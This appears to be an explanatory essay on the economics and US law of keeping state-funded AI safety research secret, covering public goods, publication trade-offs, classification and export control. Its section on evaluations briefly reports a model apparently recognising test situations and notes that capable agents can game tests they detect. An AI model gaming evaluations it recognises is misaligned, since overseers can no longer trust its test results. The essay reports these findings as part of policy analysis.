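# Secrecy in State-Funded AI Safety Research and the Loss of Benefits to Other Countries

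## State money for AI safety research and the worry about secrecy

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, finding out when they do not, and limiting the harm they can cause. Charitable donors supplied almost all of the field's grants until about 2020. Governments have since become large funders, and several treat the subject as a matter of national security. A method for making AI systems safe could help every developer in the world, but governments often do not share the security research they fund. They can classify results, which formally restricts them to people with a security clearance and a need to know. They can also control the export of results or leave them unpublished. Withholding research may keep something dangerous from a rival, but it may also leave developers abroad with less safe systems, whose failures can affect the country that funded the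 research.

### What the research covers

AI safety research has no agreed definition. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) includes measures against accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, from biased decisions and privacy breaches today to a loss of human control in the future. Most of the technical work involves changing how developers train models, studying how models work internally, testing them, or preventing people from misusing them.

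The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model is trained on these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Researchers published the technique as safety work in 2017, and it is now a standard step in making commercial language models. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset and essay on the field from 2005 to June 2026, counts 25 papers on this family of methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Economists call this kind of benefit a spillover because it goes to people who did not pay for the research.

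Inspecting a model's internals is harder because a language model works by passing numbers through many layers of calculation, and people can't read the numbers in between, called activations. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published Natural Language Autoencoders, a tool that turns activations into readable text. The company used it to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that a developer could have missed by looking only at the model's answers. The text suggested that the model had identified the situation as a test in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real-world traffic.

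An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often run before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has one in which a model must carry out a simulated attack on a computer network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the same month. The AI Security Institute has also published a comparison of cyber abilities which found that two recent open models, whose files anyone can download, perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. (Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time.)

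A common safeguard against misuse is a filter, a separate model that reads each request and draft reply and blocks any that would, for example, help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

### Who pays

The companies that build frontier models do much of the safety research themselves, and public tallies of safety funding leave out their in-house spending. Any figure for the state's share is therefore a share of publicly known spending only.

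Philanthropy is the oldest visible source of money for AI safety research. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of donors, Coefficient is more than doubling its giving to AI safety in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. Laboratories often receive money from several kinds of source. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, other philanthropies and a fund that AI companies support through their industry body among the laboratory's donors.

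*A genealogy of AI safety* also has the best tally of state funding. It itemises $763.6 million of grants to the field, including the following public grants.

| Public funder | Kind | Recorded amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it | Civilian | $159 million |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Safeguarded AI programme | Civilian | $74 million |
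| Canada's AI safety institute | Civilian | $36.5 million |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF), Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Civilian | $20 million |
| Australia's AI safety institute | Civilian | $19.7 million |
| US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 | Civilian | $10 million |
| US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), GARD programme | Defence | $10 million |
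| EU AI Office | Civilian | $9.8 million |

These rows add up to about $339 million, or 44% of the total, but that percentage could be too high or too low. The tally includes only $177 million of itemised grants from Open Philanthropy, while the donor's own yearly totals come to about $305 million. Using the larger figure lowers the state's share to roughly 38%. But the tally also undercounts state money. It includes $10 million for CAISI only once, although the centre receives that sum every year. For the British institute, it includes only £100 million of founding money and one grant programme, which cannot cover the institute's running costs since then. The state's true share of the visible money may well be higher than 44%, at least until the philanthropic surge of 2026 appears in the records.

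Current budget figures are firmer for the two best-known institutes. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI-testing unit, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its annual budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

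The tally is weakest on defence and intelligence spending. Its only defence entry is DARPA's $10 million, it has no entry for an intelligence agency, and a dataset built from public records cannot include classified programmes. Broader budget figures help only a little. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT research and development spending analysis* put planned core AI research in fiscal year 2025 at $494 million for the NSF, $314 million for DARPA and $233 million for the Department of Defense, which it lists separately from DARPA. Those sums cover all AI research, and nobody outside government can tell how much went to safety. Public spending on AI is also small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported about $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, and $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025 alone.

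### Why a military wants safe AI

A weapon or planning system that fails unpredictably is of little use to an army, however well it performs at other times. If officers cannot tell when a system will fail, they must either check everything it produces, and lose the speed that made it attractive, or accept errors that may kill the wrong people.

The fullest public statement of this motive is DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for a programme DARPA runs with the NSF and CAISI. Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen US defence and intelligence agencies settled its priorities at a workshop in January 2026. The agenda starts from a gap between what companies build and what combat requires. Military systems have to work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise, run on old equipment and pass strict certification. Industry underfunds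 work on these problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return.

Some of the technical worries also arise in civilian research. A model may learn a skill that works throughout training but fails badly in a situation unlike any it was trained on. War constantly produces such situations, and an enemy has good reason to create more. DARPA therefore wants models that track their own uncertainty and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also wants better tests, because current benchmarks do not credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in the field, and capable agents can game a test once they detect it. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, found signs of such detection.

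Another reason is the risk of deliberate attack. Researchers have shown many ways to trick AI systems, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announces SABER, a two-year DARPA programme meant to test such attacks under more realistic conditions. DARPA plans to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground and air vehicles in battlefield settings. The aim is for soldiers to be able to trust the AI they depend on.

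AI Forge funds research through universities. DARPA expects to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses to its first call. The original research areas were interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping a system within human intent) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under attack). The programme has since added assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. A hospital or a bank would want most of the same things. A few items are specific to defence, such as containment software that stops an AI agent from leaking data between levels of classification.

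In Britain, civilian departments make the security case for AI safety research. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents the AI Security Institute's testing as part of national defence, alongside protection against cyberattacks and preparation for "loss of control", when autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. The Treasury listed the institute's extra £120 million under AI security, next to £165 million for defences against biological threats.

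### The argument in five premises

The worry about secrecy can lead to the argument that states should release more of the safety research they fund than their security habits would lead them to. This argument depends on several claims. There is no loss if states publish the work anyway, and the loss is small if other developers can work out the same results within months. Even a large loss might be worth accepting if publication would give a rival army something dangerous.

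1. States pay for AI safety research largely for security reasons. Blomquist and colleagues offer a rival explanation: companies bear the full cost of safety measures and capture only part of the benefit, so the market supplies too little and governments have grounds to step in even where no enemy is in view.

2. States are likely to withhold research that they pay for on those grounds. Countries may want to keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, and CAISI stopped publishing its test reports in 2026. The published plans for AI Forge point the other way: Apadula and Levin, in *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, report that participants are to share the intellectual property from its projects with one another, preferably under open-source licences.

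3. Withheld research helps other developers little or late. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that restrictions hold for long. They expect advances in interpretability and robustness to influence practice across the whole field in the end, though the barrier they have in mind is intellectual property, which is weaker than classification.

4. The loss is large, and some of it falls on the paying state itself. An AI system that escapes control or falls into criminal hands abroad can do damage across borders, so a country has an interest in the safety of systems it did not build. DARPA gives sceptics their opening when it describes AI Forge as research on "unique" national security needs, because civilian developers elsewhere would lose little by never seeing work of that sort.

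5. The security gains of secrecy do not outweigh the loss. People who want to slow the spread of military AI dispute this, and their case rests on what Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety and capability: some safety measures also make a system more capable, so a state that shares them may strengthen a rival.

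## Safety knowledge as a public good and what secrecy does to it

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable, meaning somebody can keep others from using them. Oil is rival and excludable. A stable climate is neither, so it is a public good, and a global one because people in every country enjoy it. Satellite networks and academic journals are club goods because many people can use them at once, but the owner can shut outsiders out. These examples come from Blomquist and colleagues, who apply the classification to AI safety.

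Knowledge is rarely rival, so one person's use of it usually doesn't reduce its value to others. Hemel and Ouellette (2016), in *Knowledge Goods and Nation-States*, point out that a drug works just as well for one patient when another patient abroad takes it too. They make an exception for antibiotics, which become less effective with wide use. Some AI safety tests also become less useful when they are shared. Once the questions are public, developers can train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and a good score is then weak evidence that the model is safe.

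Most safety methods do not become less useful when more people use them. If a laboratory in Seoul adopts a training technique from London, the technique works as well in London as it did before. Classifying the technique affects only who may use it.

| Thing | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety method in a published paper | No | No | Global public good |
| The same method, classified | No | Yes | Club good for people with a clearance in one country |
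| The same method, shared among allied governments | No | Yes | Club good with several states as members |
| A trained model that outsiders can use only through its owner's interface | Partly | Yes | Close to a private good |

Access to a model through an interface is partly rival because each request uses hardware that could have served another user. In this respect it resembles the Suez Canal, which Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, lists among clubs that can get crowded and can charge a toll. A foreign hospital that rents access benefits from the model's safety training without learning how the developer did it. Such access does not help a foreign company that trains its own models.

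*Which Information Should the UK and US AISI Share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) proposes three tiers of information for sharing within a club of allies, the network of national AI safety institutes: "No Brainers", which the British and American institutes would gain by sharing; a "Gray Area", which needs more care; and "High Trust" information, which they would probably not benefit from sharing. The main risk is leaks, which become more likely as more members hold the information.

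Excluding people from a non-rival good seems wasteful, because one more person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. The usual justification is that exclusion lets the producer earn money. A patent lets an inventor charge foreign users, and Hemel and Ouellette describe patent treaties as a way for countries to recover part of what their research gives to others. A classified method earns no licence fees abroad, so the case for classifying it has to be that the knowledge is worth more when an opponent lacks it.

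*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that there are cases where two sides can share the same knowledge but cannot both gain an advantage from it. In one of its games, an attacker and a defender compete over two locations, and an AI system has information that affects the payoffs. If only the defender gets the system's advice, the defender does better. If both get it, each can expect a payoff of 1/2, which the game's symmetry would have given them without any advice.

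### One purchase, two benefits

A defence ministry that funds a method for detecting uncertainty in a model's outputs gets more dependable weapons. If the method becomes public, hospitals and foreign developers get more dependable models too. Economists call this joint production, because the same spending yields both a private benefit and a public one.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out how it changes the theory. In their model a buyer divides an income between ordinary consumption and a good with price p. Each unit of the good yields β units of a private benefit x and γ units of a public benefit z. Everybody enjoys Z, the total of all the z that buyers generate. The buyer keeps purchasing until

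p = β·v(x) + γ·v(Z),

where v(x) and v(Z) are the amounts of ordinary consumption that the buyer would give up for one more unit of each benefit. The buyer's interest in x therefore pays for some z that others enjoy free of charge.

With a pure public good, each member of a group tends to contribute less when the others contribute more. A private benefit from contributing weakens that tendency, and can reverse it if the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Cornes and Sandler compare the private benefit to a property right, because it gives the contributor a gain that does not depend on what others do.

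Their main application is NATO. Strategic nuclear forces deterred attacks on all the allies at once, and covering a new member did not reduce the protection of the others. Conventional forces protect less widely because an army that must hold a longer front is thinner everywhere, and a country can call its own troops home. In the 1960s NATO relied on nuclear deterrence, and the theory predicted that allies would spend less as their partners spent more. Under the later doctrine of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, the alliance planned to meet an attack in stages with every class of weapon. European allies now needed their own conventional forces, which complemented the nuclear ones, so the theory predicted less free riding. Cornes and Sandler report that a test on nine allies strongly supported this prediction.

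This is encouraging for AI safety in one respect, because armies want dependable systems for their own reasons and so will pay for research that nobody would fund for the world's sake alone. Cornes and Sandler treat β and γ as fixed, which is reasonable for a nuclear arsenal, since a NATO member could hardly buy a deterrent and then withdraw the protection it gave its neighbours. But a government that buys safety research can classify the results, keeping the private benefit while pushing γ towards zero.

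Secrecy does not quite reduce the benefit to other countries to zero. Blomquist and colleagues separate the core good, AI systems that work safely, from the tools that produce it. Outsiders cannot use a classified tool, but they are still better off if it prevents a foreign army's AI from attacking the wrong target or escaping control. They lose the benefit of their own developers using the tool, which for most civilian purposes is likely to be much the larger part of the total benefit.

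The size of the loss also depends on how many people in other countries could use the result. Hemel and Ouellette give cranberry research as an example of knowledge with a mostly domestic market. The United States grows over three-quarters of the world's cranberries and eats nearly three-quarters of its own crop, so American funders get most of the benefit of studying them. A few items on DARPA's AI Forge agenda are similar, such as the containment software for classified data. Interpretability and robustness research is useful wherever people build or run AI systems, so classifying it shuts out far more people.

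### Best shots and weakest links

Economists long assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Supply equals the largest contribution under the best-shot rule and the smallest under the weakest-link rule. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies these ideas to states. One country's successful mission is enough to deflect an asteroid, whereas eradicating polio requires every country to eliminate it, since the virus can spread again from the last place that harbours it. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts.

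In a weakest-link case, a country that does less lowers the total for everyone, including itself, so it gains little by leaving the work to others. In a best-shot case, a country that expects another to do better has no reason to contribute. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder than usual under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people play both kinds of game and the ordinary summation game. The results strongly confirmed the theory.

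The remedies also differ. When the weakest link decides the outcome, Sandler recommends building up the capacity of the countries that lag behind. For best-shot goods, he recommends relying on a rich or dominant country, or on institutions that pool several countries' efforts.

Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot public good, because once one team has invented a method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second team that invents it adds little. Spillovers and large upfront fixed costs discourage private investors, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A large state that wants the result for its own reasons is therefore a natural funder.

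Any developer with a sufficiently capable system could cause an accident, so the protection a safety method provides depends on how widely it is used. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If one developer has a secret method that eliminates its own risk, the chance falls only to 8.6%. If all ten use a published method that halves their risk, it falls to 4.9%.

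Of the rules Sandler lists, the weighted sum, in which some contributions count for more than others, seems to fit the use of safety methods best. A strict weakest-link rule would be too strong, because a leading laboratory's failure could do more damage than a small company's. Small companies still matter, though. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

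Discovering how to make AI safe is therefore a best-shot good, because only the most capable state needs to succeed. Safety in the world is closer to a weakest-link good, because it depends largely on the developers who most need help. If the state that makes a discovery keeps it secret, those developers never learn of it.

Casper and colleagues also report that many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with existing methods, which weakens this argument. Where developers ignore published methods, publishing another will do little, and better incentives might do more for the weakest links than better knowledge. Secrecy then causes a loss only where developers would use a new method if they had it.

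### How well the public-good label fits

Blomquist and colleagues ask whether "global public good" is the right name for AI safety and give a qualified yes. The computing power, money and specialist staff that go into safety research are rival and excludable. The knowledge that comes out of it often has the character of a public good. They distinguish three layers at which the label might apply:

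- **Technical tools**, such as open-source tests and safety protocols, which lose nothing by wide use but may also make systems more capable.
- **Scientific understanding**, which gains from wide participation, although the experts who can apply it are concentrated in a few places.
- **Institutions and practices**, such as procedures for responding to incidents, which other countries can copy, though they need trained people to run them.

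They do not settle on one layer, and they recommend no particular policy.

The biggest technical obstacle they find is that some safety research is entangled with work that makes models stronger. Content monitoring, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from that work, but reliability improvements and much of the research on alignment, which tries to give models the aims that people intend, are not. Evaluation frameworks appear on both of their lists because some need only a good protocol, while others need an AI system that can reason well. A government therefore cannot decide what to release by field alone, since two projects in the same field may carry quite different risks.

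The public good label also has political drawbacks. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier models may feel less responsible for it. Companies may invest less if others expect them to give their results away. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the national security label attracts attention and money, but it can narrow the range of risks that people study and make it harder for countries to work together.

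Their analysis is most convincing about outcomes, because nobody can reserve a lower risk of runaway AI for paying customers. It is less convincing about methods. They expect safety advances to spread because open papers and open code have been the norm in the field. Secrecy removes that norm, so a classified method becomes a public good only when the state releases it, somebody leaks it or somebody else works it out.

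### When a self-interested state would publish

Suppose a government has already paid for a safety finding and counts only gains and losses to its own citizens. It will publish if

u × r × L > s.

Here u is the share of foreign developers who would adopt the method, and r is how much the chance of a serious accident abroad would fall if they all did. L is the harm such an accident would do to the home country, and s is the harm to its security from publishing.

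The following figures are invented. Half of foreign developers would adopt the method (u = 0.5), full adoption would lower the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point (r = 0.01), and the accident would cost the home country $1 trillion. Publishing is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to the home country. If the accident would also cost other countries $4 trillion, publishing is worth $25 billion to the world.

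Now suppose s is $10 billion. The government keeps the finding secret because publishing it would leave its citizens $5 billion worse off, even though the world as a whole would be $15 billion better off. The same happens for any s between $5 billion and $25 billion. The state publishes out of self-interest when s is below $5 billion, and secrecy is better even for the world when s is above $25 billion, at least if all of s is a real loss.

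Hemel and Ouellette derive a similar gap for the decision to fund research. In their model, a self-interested state A spends up to the level x at which the marginal benefit to its own citizens equals the marginal cost, B′A(x) = C′(x). At the global optimum, the sum of the marginal benefits in all countries equals the marginal cost. Because each extra dollar of research brings a smaller benefit than the last, state A stops spending before it reaches that optimum. A state can therefore deprive other countries of benefits both by funding too little research and by withholding the results of what it funds.

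A smaller country has less reason to publish. If the accident would cost it only $50 billion of the $5 trillion total, its own gain from publishing falls to $250 million, while the world's gain stays at $25 billion. Publishing may also do less harm to its security, but that harm won't necessarily shrink as much as the gain.

Sharing only with allies can preserve some of the benefit that secrecy would forfeit. Suppose that allied developers would bring u to 0.2 and that telling only them carries a security cost of $1 billion. The home country gains $2 billion and pays $1 billion, so it shares. The world gains $10 billion before costs, $15 billion less than full publication would have brought.

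Part of s, the cost of publishing to the home country, may be a rival's gain. If s is $30 billion and $10 billion of this is an advantage that passes to a rival state, that $10 billion cancels out in a count of the whole world's gains and losses, leaving a cost of $20 billion. This is less than the $25 billion benefit, so publishing is still better for the world even though s is above the range given earlier. Few governments would accept this reasoning, and they have good grounds to object if the rival is likely to use its advantage to start a war, which destroys far more than it transfers. A government that cares only about its lead will make the opposite mistake of counting every benefit to the rival as a loss, even safer hospitals.

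The size of s depends on the research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider whether joint work would strengthen a rival, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They find that research on verification (ways to check what others are doing with AI) and on shared protocols may be suitable even for rivals. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of safety work that also improves performance. Casper and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that sharing much of what safety researchers learn serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". If they are right, the inequality holds for much of the field even when adoption is poor. The home country in the example would still gain $200 million with u at only 0.02.

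The formula's weak point is r, because nobody has measured how far a single safety method lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar accident, and a tenfold error in r changes the answer tenfold. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which disagreements matter than for settling them. Two officials who agree about s may still disagree about publication because one of them doubts that foreign developers would use the method.

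### Delay and permanent loss

A finding that one state withholds is usually lost to others only for a time, whereas the example treats the benefit as a single sum that is lost for good. Archibugi and Filippetti, in *Knowledge as Global Public Good*, observe that armies and companies develop knowledge to use against their rivals but seldom manage to keep it to themselves. If others will rediscover the method, the benefit lost to secrecy is the yearly benefit of using it multiplied by the number of years until they do.

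If the cut of 1 percentage point applies to the chance of an accident in any one year, withholding the method costs the world $25 billion a year. The total is $12.5 billion if other researchers find it after six months and $125 billion if they need five years. Open models lag the frontier by 3 to 12 months, which is at best a rough guide to how long rediscovery would take. A delay of that length would put the loss between about $6 billion and $25 billion. But developers of open models can study published papers and the behaviour of the leading models, whereas a classified method may leave no trace. They also have a commercial reason to catch up in capability, which is stronger than the reason to catch up in safety.

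Rediscovery reduces the security gain, s, as well as the benefit on the other side of the inequality. If a rival would have found the method within a year, secrecy gives only one year's advantage. The two may shrink at different rates, because a rival army with a large research budget will probably rediscover a method sooner than a small company or a poor country's health service. In that case, secrecy continues to deprive everyone else of the method after the state it was aimed at has found it.

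Sometimes delay is as bad as permanent loss. By the time a paper appears, developers may have abandoned the type of model its method suits, or the accident the method would have prevented may have already happened. Secrecy also costs money when a second team has to pay to rediscover the method, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

### What the researchers would otherwise have done

So far the comparison has been between publishing a finding and withholding it. But a government first has to decide whether to fund secret research, and a scientist whether to join it, and those decisions depend on what would happen without the project.

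An official might offer a research institute several million dollars to set up a centre for AI safety, on condition that the results stay confidential. The institute might welcome the condition, because some of the ideas may turn out to make AI more capable or more dangerous, and nobody would press it to release them. It might also worry that it is worse at keeping secrets than an AI company and that the dangerous ideas would leak.

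Whether secret state-funded safety research leaves the rest of the world worse off depends on how the government would otherwise have spent the money and where the staff would otherwise have worked. If the money would have gone to tanks and the staff would have worked outside AI safety, no open research is lost. Other countries may even gain a little, because the government's own systems become safer. If the staff would have published the same work at a university, the rest of the world loses all of it, at least until others repeat it.

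Most cases will fall in between. Suppose the centre hires 20 researchers (the numbers are again invented). Eight are new to the field, and 12 come from laboratories that publish their work. Those laboratories replace five of the 12, so open research loses the work of seven people. Counting all 20 hires as a loss would nearly triple that figure.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a large international safety project could attract researchers who would not otherwise work on AI safety, because of its prestige, computing power and access to models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that such a project might discourage leading laboratories from doing their own safety research, and recommends joint appointments to keep them involved. Neither paper discusses secret national laboratories, to which these arguments apply imperfectly. Secrecy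 makes joint appointments harder and may put off scientists who want to publish, but a company is less likely to cut its own safety research because of results it cannot see.

Sandler notes that when one country contributes more to a global public good, others partly respond by contributing less. Open research by a rich state may therefore lead other governments to spend less on their own research, which reduces the net gain from publishing. Secrecy removes this reason to spend less, but other governments may then pay to repeat the same work.

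A shortage of trained people probably limits AI safety research more than a shortage of money at the moment. Philanthropic funding for the field is growing quickly in 2026, but a new specialist takes years to train. Blomquist and colleagues count specialist talent among the field's rival inputs. A scientist in a classified laboratory is not available to an open one, so new secret programmes are more likely to take people from open research, at least for some years.

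Yet requiring openness can prevent research from being done. Suppose a project would cost the defence ministry $10 million. The results are worth $11 million to the army if rivals cannot read them and $6 million if they can. Publishing them would also make AI safer abroad, which the ministry values at $2 million. The open version is therefore worth $8 million to the ministry, so it will fund the project only if the results stay secret. If all such research had to be public, the project would not go ahead unless another funder covered the missing $2 million.

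## The legal ways research is withheld

The United States has several legal ways to keep the results of state-funded research secret. They differ in whom they bind and how long they last.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official with authority from the president | Government staff and contractors with clearances | On a set date, or earlier after a review |
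| "Born secret" nuclear data | Congress, by statute | Anyone who has the data | When the Department of Energy releases the data |
| Controlled unclassified information | The agency responsible for the information | Agencies, and contractors through their contracts | When the agency lifts the control |
| Defence distribution statement | The Defense Department office responsible for the document | Agencies and contractors that receive it | When the office changes the statement |
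| Prepublication review | The agency that employed or paid the author | Authors who signed an agreement or contract | When the agency approves the text; the duty to submit may last for life |
| Invention secrecy order | The Patent Office, at a defence agency's request | The inventor and others who know of the order | After a year, unless the Patent Office renews it |
| Export control | The Commerce or State Department | Anyone who wants to export the item | When the department grants a licence or drops the control |
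| Restriction by place | The laboratory and the department that owns it | Everyone without access to the site | When the laboratory lets the work out |
| Non-publication | Whoever has the results | Nobody | When somebody publishes |

### Classification

American classification rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still governed in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, announced new appeal procedures under it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

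- The official has the authority to classify, from the president or through an agency head.
- The federal government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it for the government.
- The information falls into at least one of eight categories: military plans, weapons and operations; information from foreign governments; intelligence and cryptology; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; the protection of nuclear materials; the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security; and weapons of mass destruction.
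- The official can describe the damage that disclosure would be likely to do to national security.

The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Almost any AI safety finding from a defence project could fit the category for scientific and technological matters, so the duty to describe the damage limits classification more than the category requirement does.

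The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This protection is limited, because an agency that pays for interpretability research on the grounds that soldiers need it has already linked the research to national security, and much AI safety research is applied rather than basic. A company that studies its own models with its own money is better protected, because the government neither owns nor controls the results. No federal agency has a general power to classify private AI research, and an agency that tried to stop a private author from publishing would face a heavy burden in court under the First Amendment.

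Classification also spreads from one document to the next. Anyone who copies or paraphrases a classified fact into a new document must carry the marking over. If researchers include one classified failure rate in an otherwise open paper, they must remove that passage before publishing the rest.

The official who classifies something must set a date or event for its declassification. If no earlier date suits, the default is ten years, and the official can extend it to 25. Most records with lasting historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years, though agencies can claim exemptions. The Federation of American Scientists praised the executive order that sets these rules for its principle that no information may stay classified indefinitely. Even ten years is a long time in AI. As of December 2026, the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest, has been public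 for less than ten years.

Members of the public can ask for an earlier review, and a panel of senior officials hears the final appeals. Its decisions bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. But according to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. With that backlog, a foreign developer who needs a safety method this year will not get it through this process.

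### Nuclear data that are secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts certain nuclear data without any official having to decide to restrict them. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has released. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because they are restricted as soon as they exist. They have no automatic release date.

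The government holds that the rule applies even to a private person who works something out from public sources. In 1979 it obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a rule.

The Atomic Energy Act applies to AI safety research only where the subject is nuclear, and Congress has passed no comparable law for AI or biology. The answer key for a test of whether a chatbot can explain bomb design may contain Restricted Data, while a general method of training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests would not.

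### Controls on unclassified work

Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. A 2010 executive order created the category to replace the inconsistent labels agencies had been using, such as "For Official Use Only". The National Archives keeps the list of permitted types. Access requires a lawful government purpose but no security clearance. The type most relevant to AI is controlled technical information, which has a military or space use. A university that handles such material under a contract must keep it on secured computers and limit who sees it.

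A distribution statement is a label on a Defense Department technical document that specifies who may receive it. Statement A allows public release. B limits the document to US government agencies, C to those agencies and their contractors, D to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the Defense Department alone. Under F, the responsible office decides each case. Classified documents can have these labels too, but the labels matter most for unclassified reports, which would otherwise have no stated audience. A D label keeps a report from a hospital in Brazil or a start-up in Seoul much as a Secret classification would.

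Prepublication review requires people to show a text to the government before anyone else sees it. Many people with access to classified information accept this duty in a secrecy agreement, some for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not argue that the book contained classified information. Reviewers are supposed to look for classified facts, but an author who disagrees with them must appeal or sue, and the text stays unpublished in the meantime.

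A standard clause in defence contracts forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause exempts information that is already public and projects that the officer has declared in writing to be fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication. A laboratory that wants to publish should therefore get that declaration before it starts work.

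### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies any patent application that might bear on national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor never received government money. An order lasts up to a year, but the Patent Office can renew it as often as the agency asks. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, most of them renewals from earlier years. Inventors can claim compensation, and those who disobey risk up to two years in prison.

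AI safety researchers mostly publish their methods as papers and code without seeking patents, so this legal tool applies to little of the field's work. It would matter more for safety hardware, such as a chip that limits what a model can do, because chip makers patent their designs.

### Export control and deemed exports

Export control leaves information open to Americans but restricts sharing it with everyone else. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department has stricter rules for weapons. Both sets of rules apply to technical knowledge as well as goods, so emailing a design abroad or explaining it to someone there by phone is an export.

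The regulations also cover "deemed exports." If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule no longer applies once the colleague becomes a US citizen or permanent resident. Export control can therefore bar one engineer from a file that another in the same office may read, whereas classification would bar both unless they had clearances.

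Two exclusions keep most academic work outside the dual-use rules. The first covers published information, which anyone may send anywhere once it is publicly available with no restrictions on sharing it further. The second covers fundamental research, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. To qualify, the researchers must also have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university that gives its sponsor a veto over publication therefore risks losing the exclusion for that project, and may then need licences for its own foreign students. The weapons rules have a similar exclusion, but it covers only work at accredited American universities.

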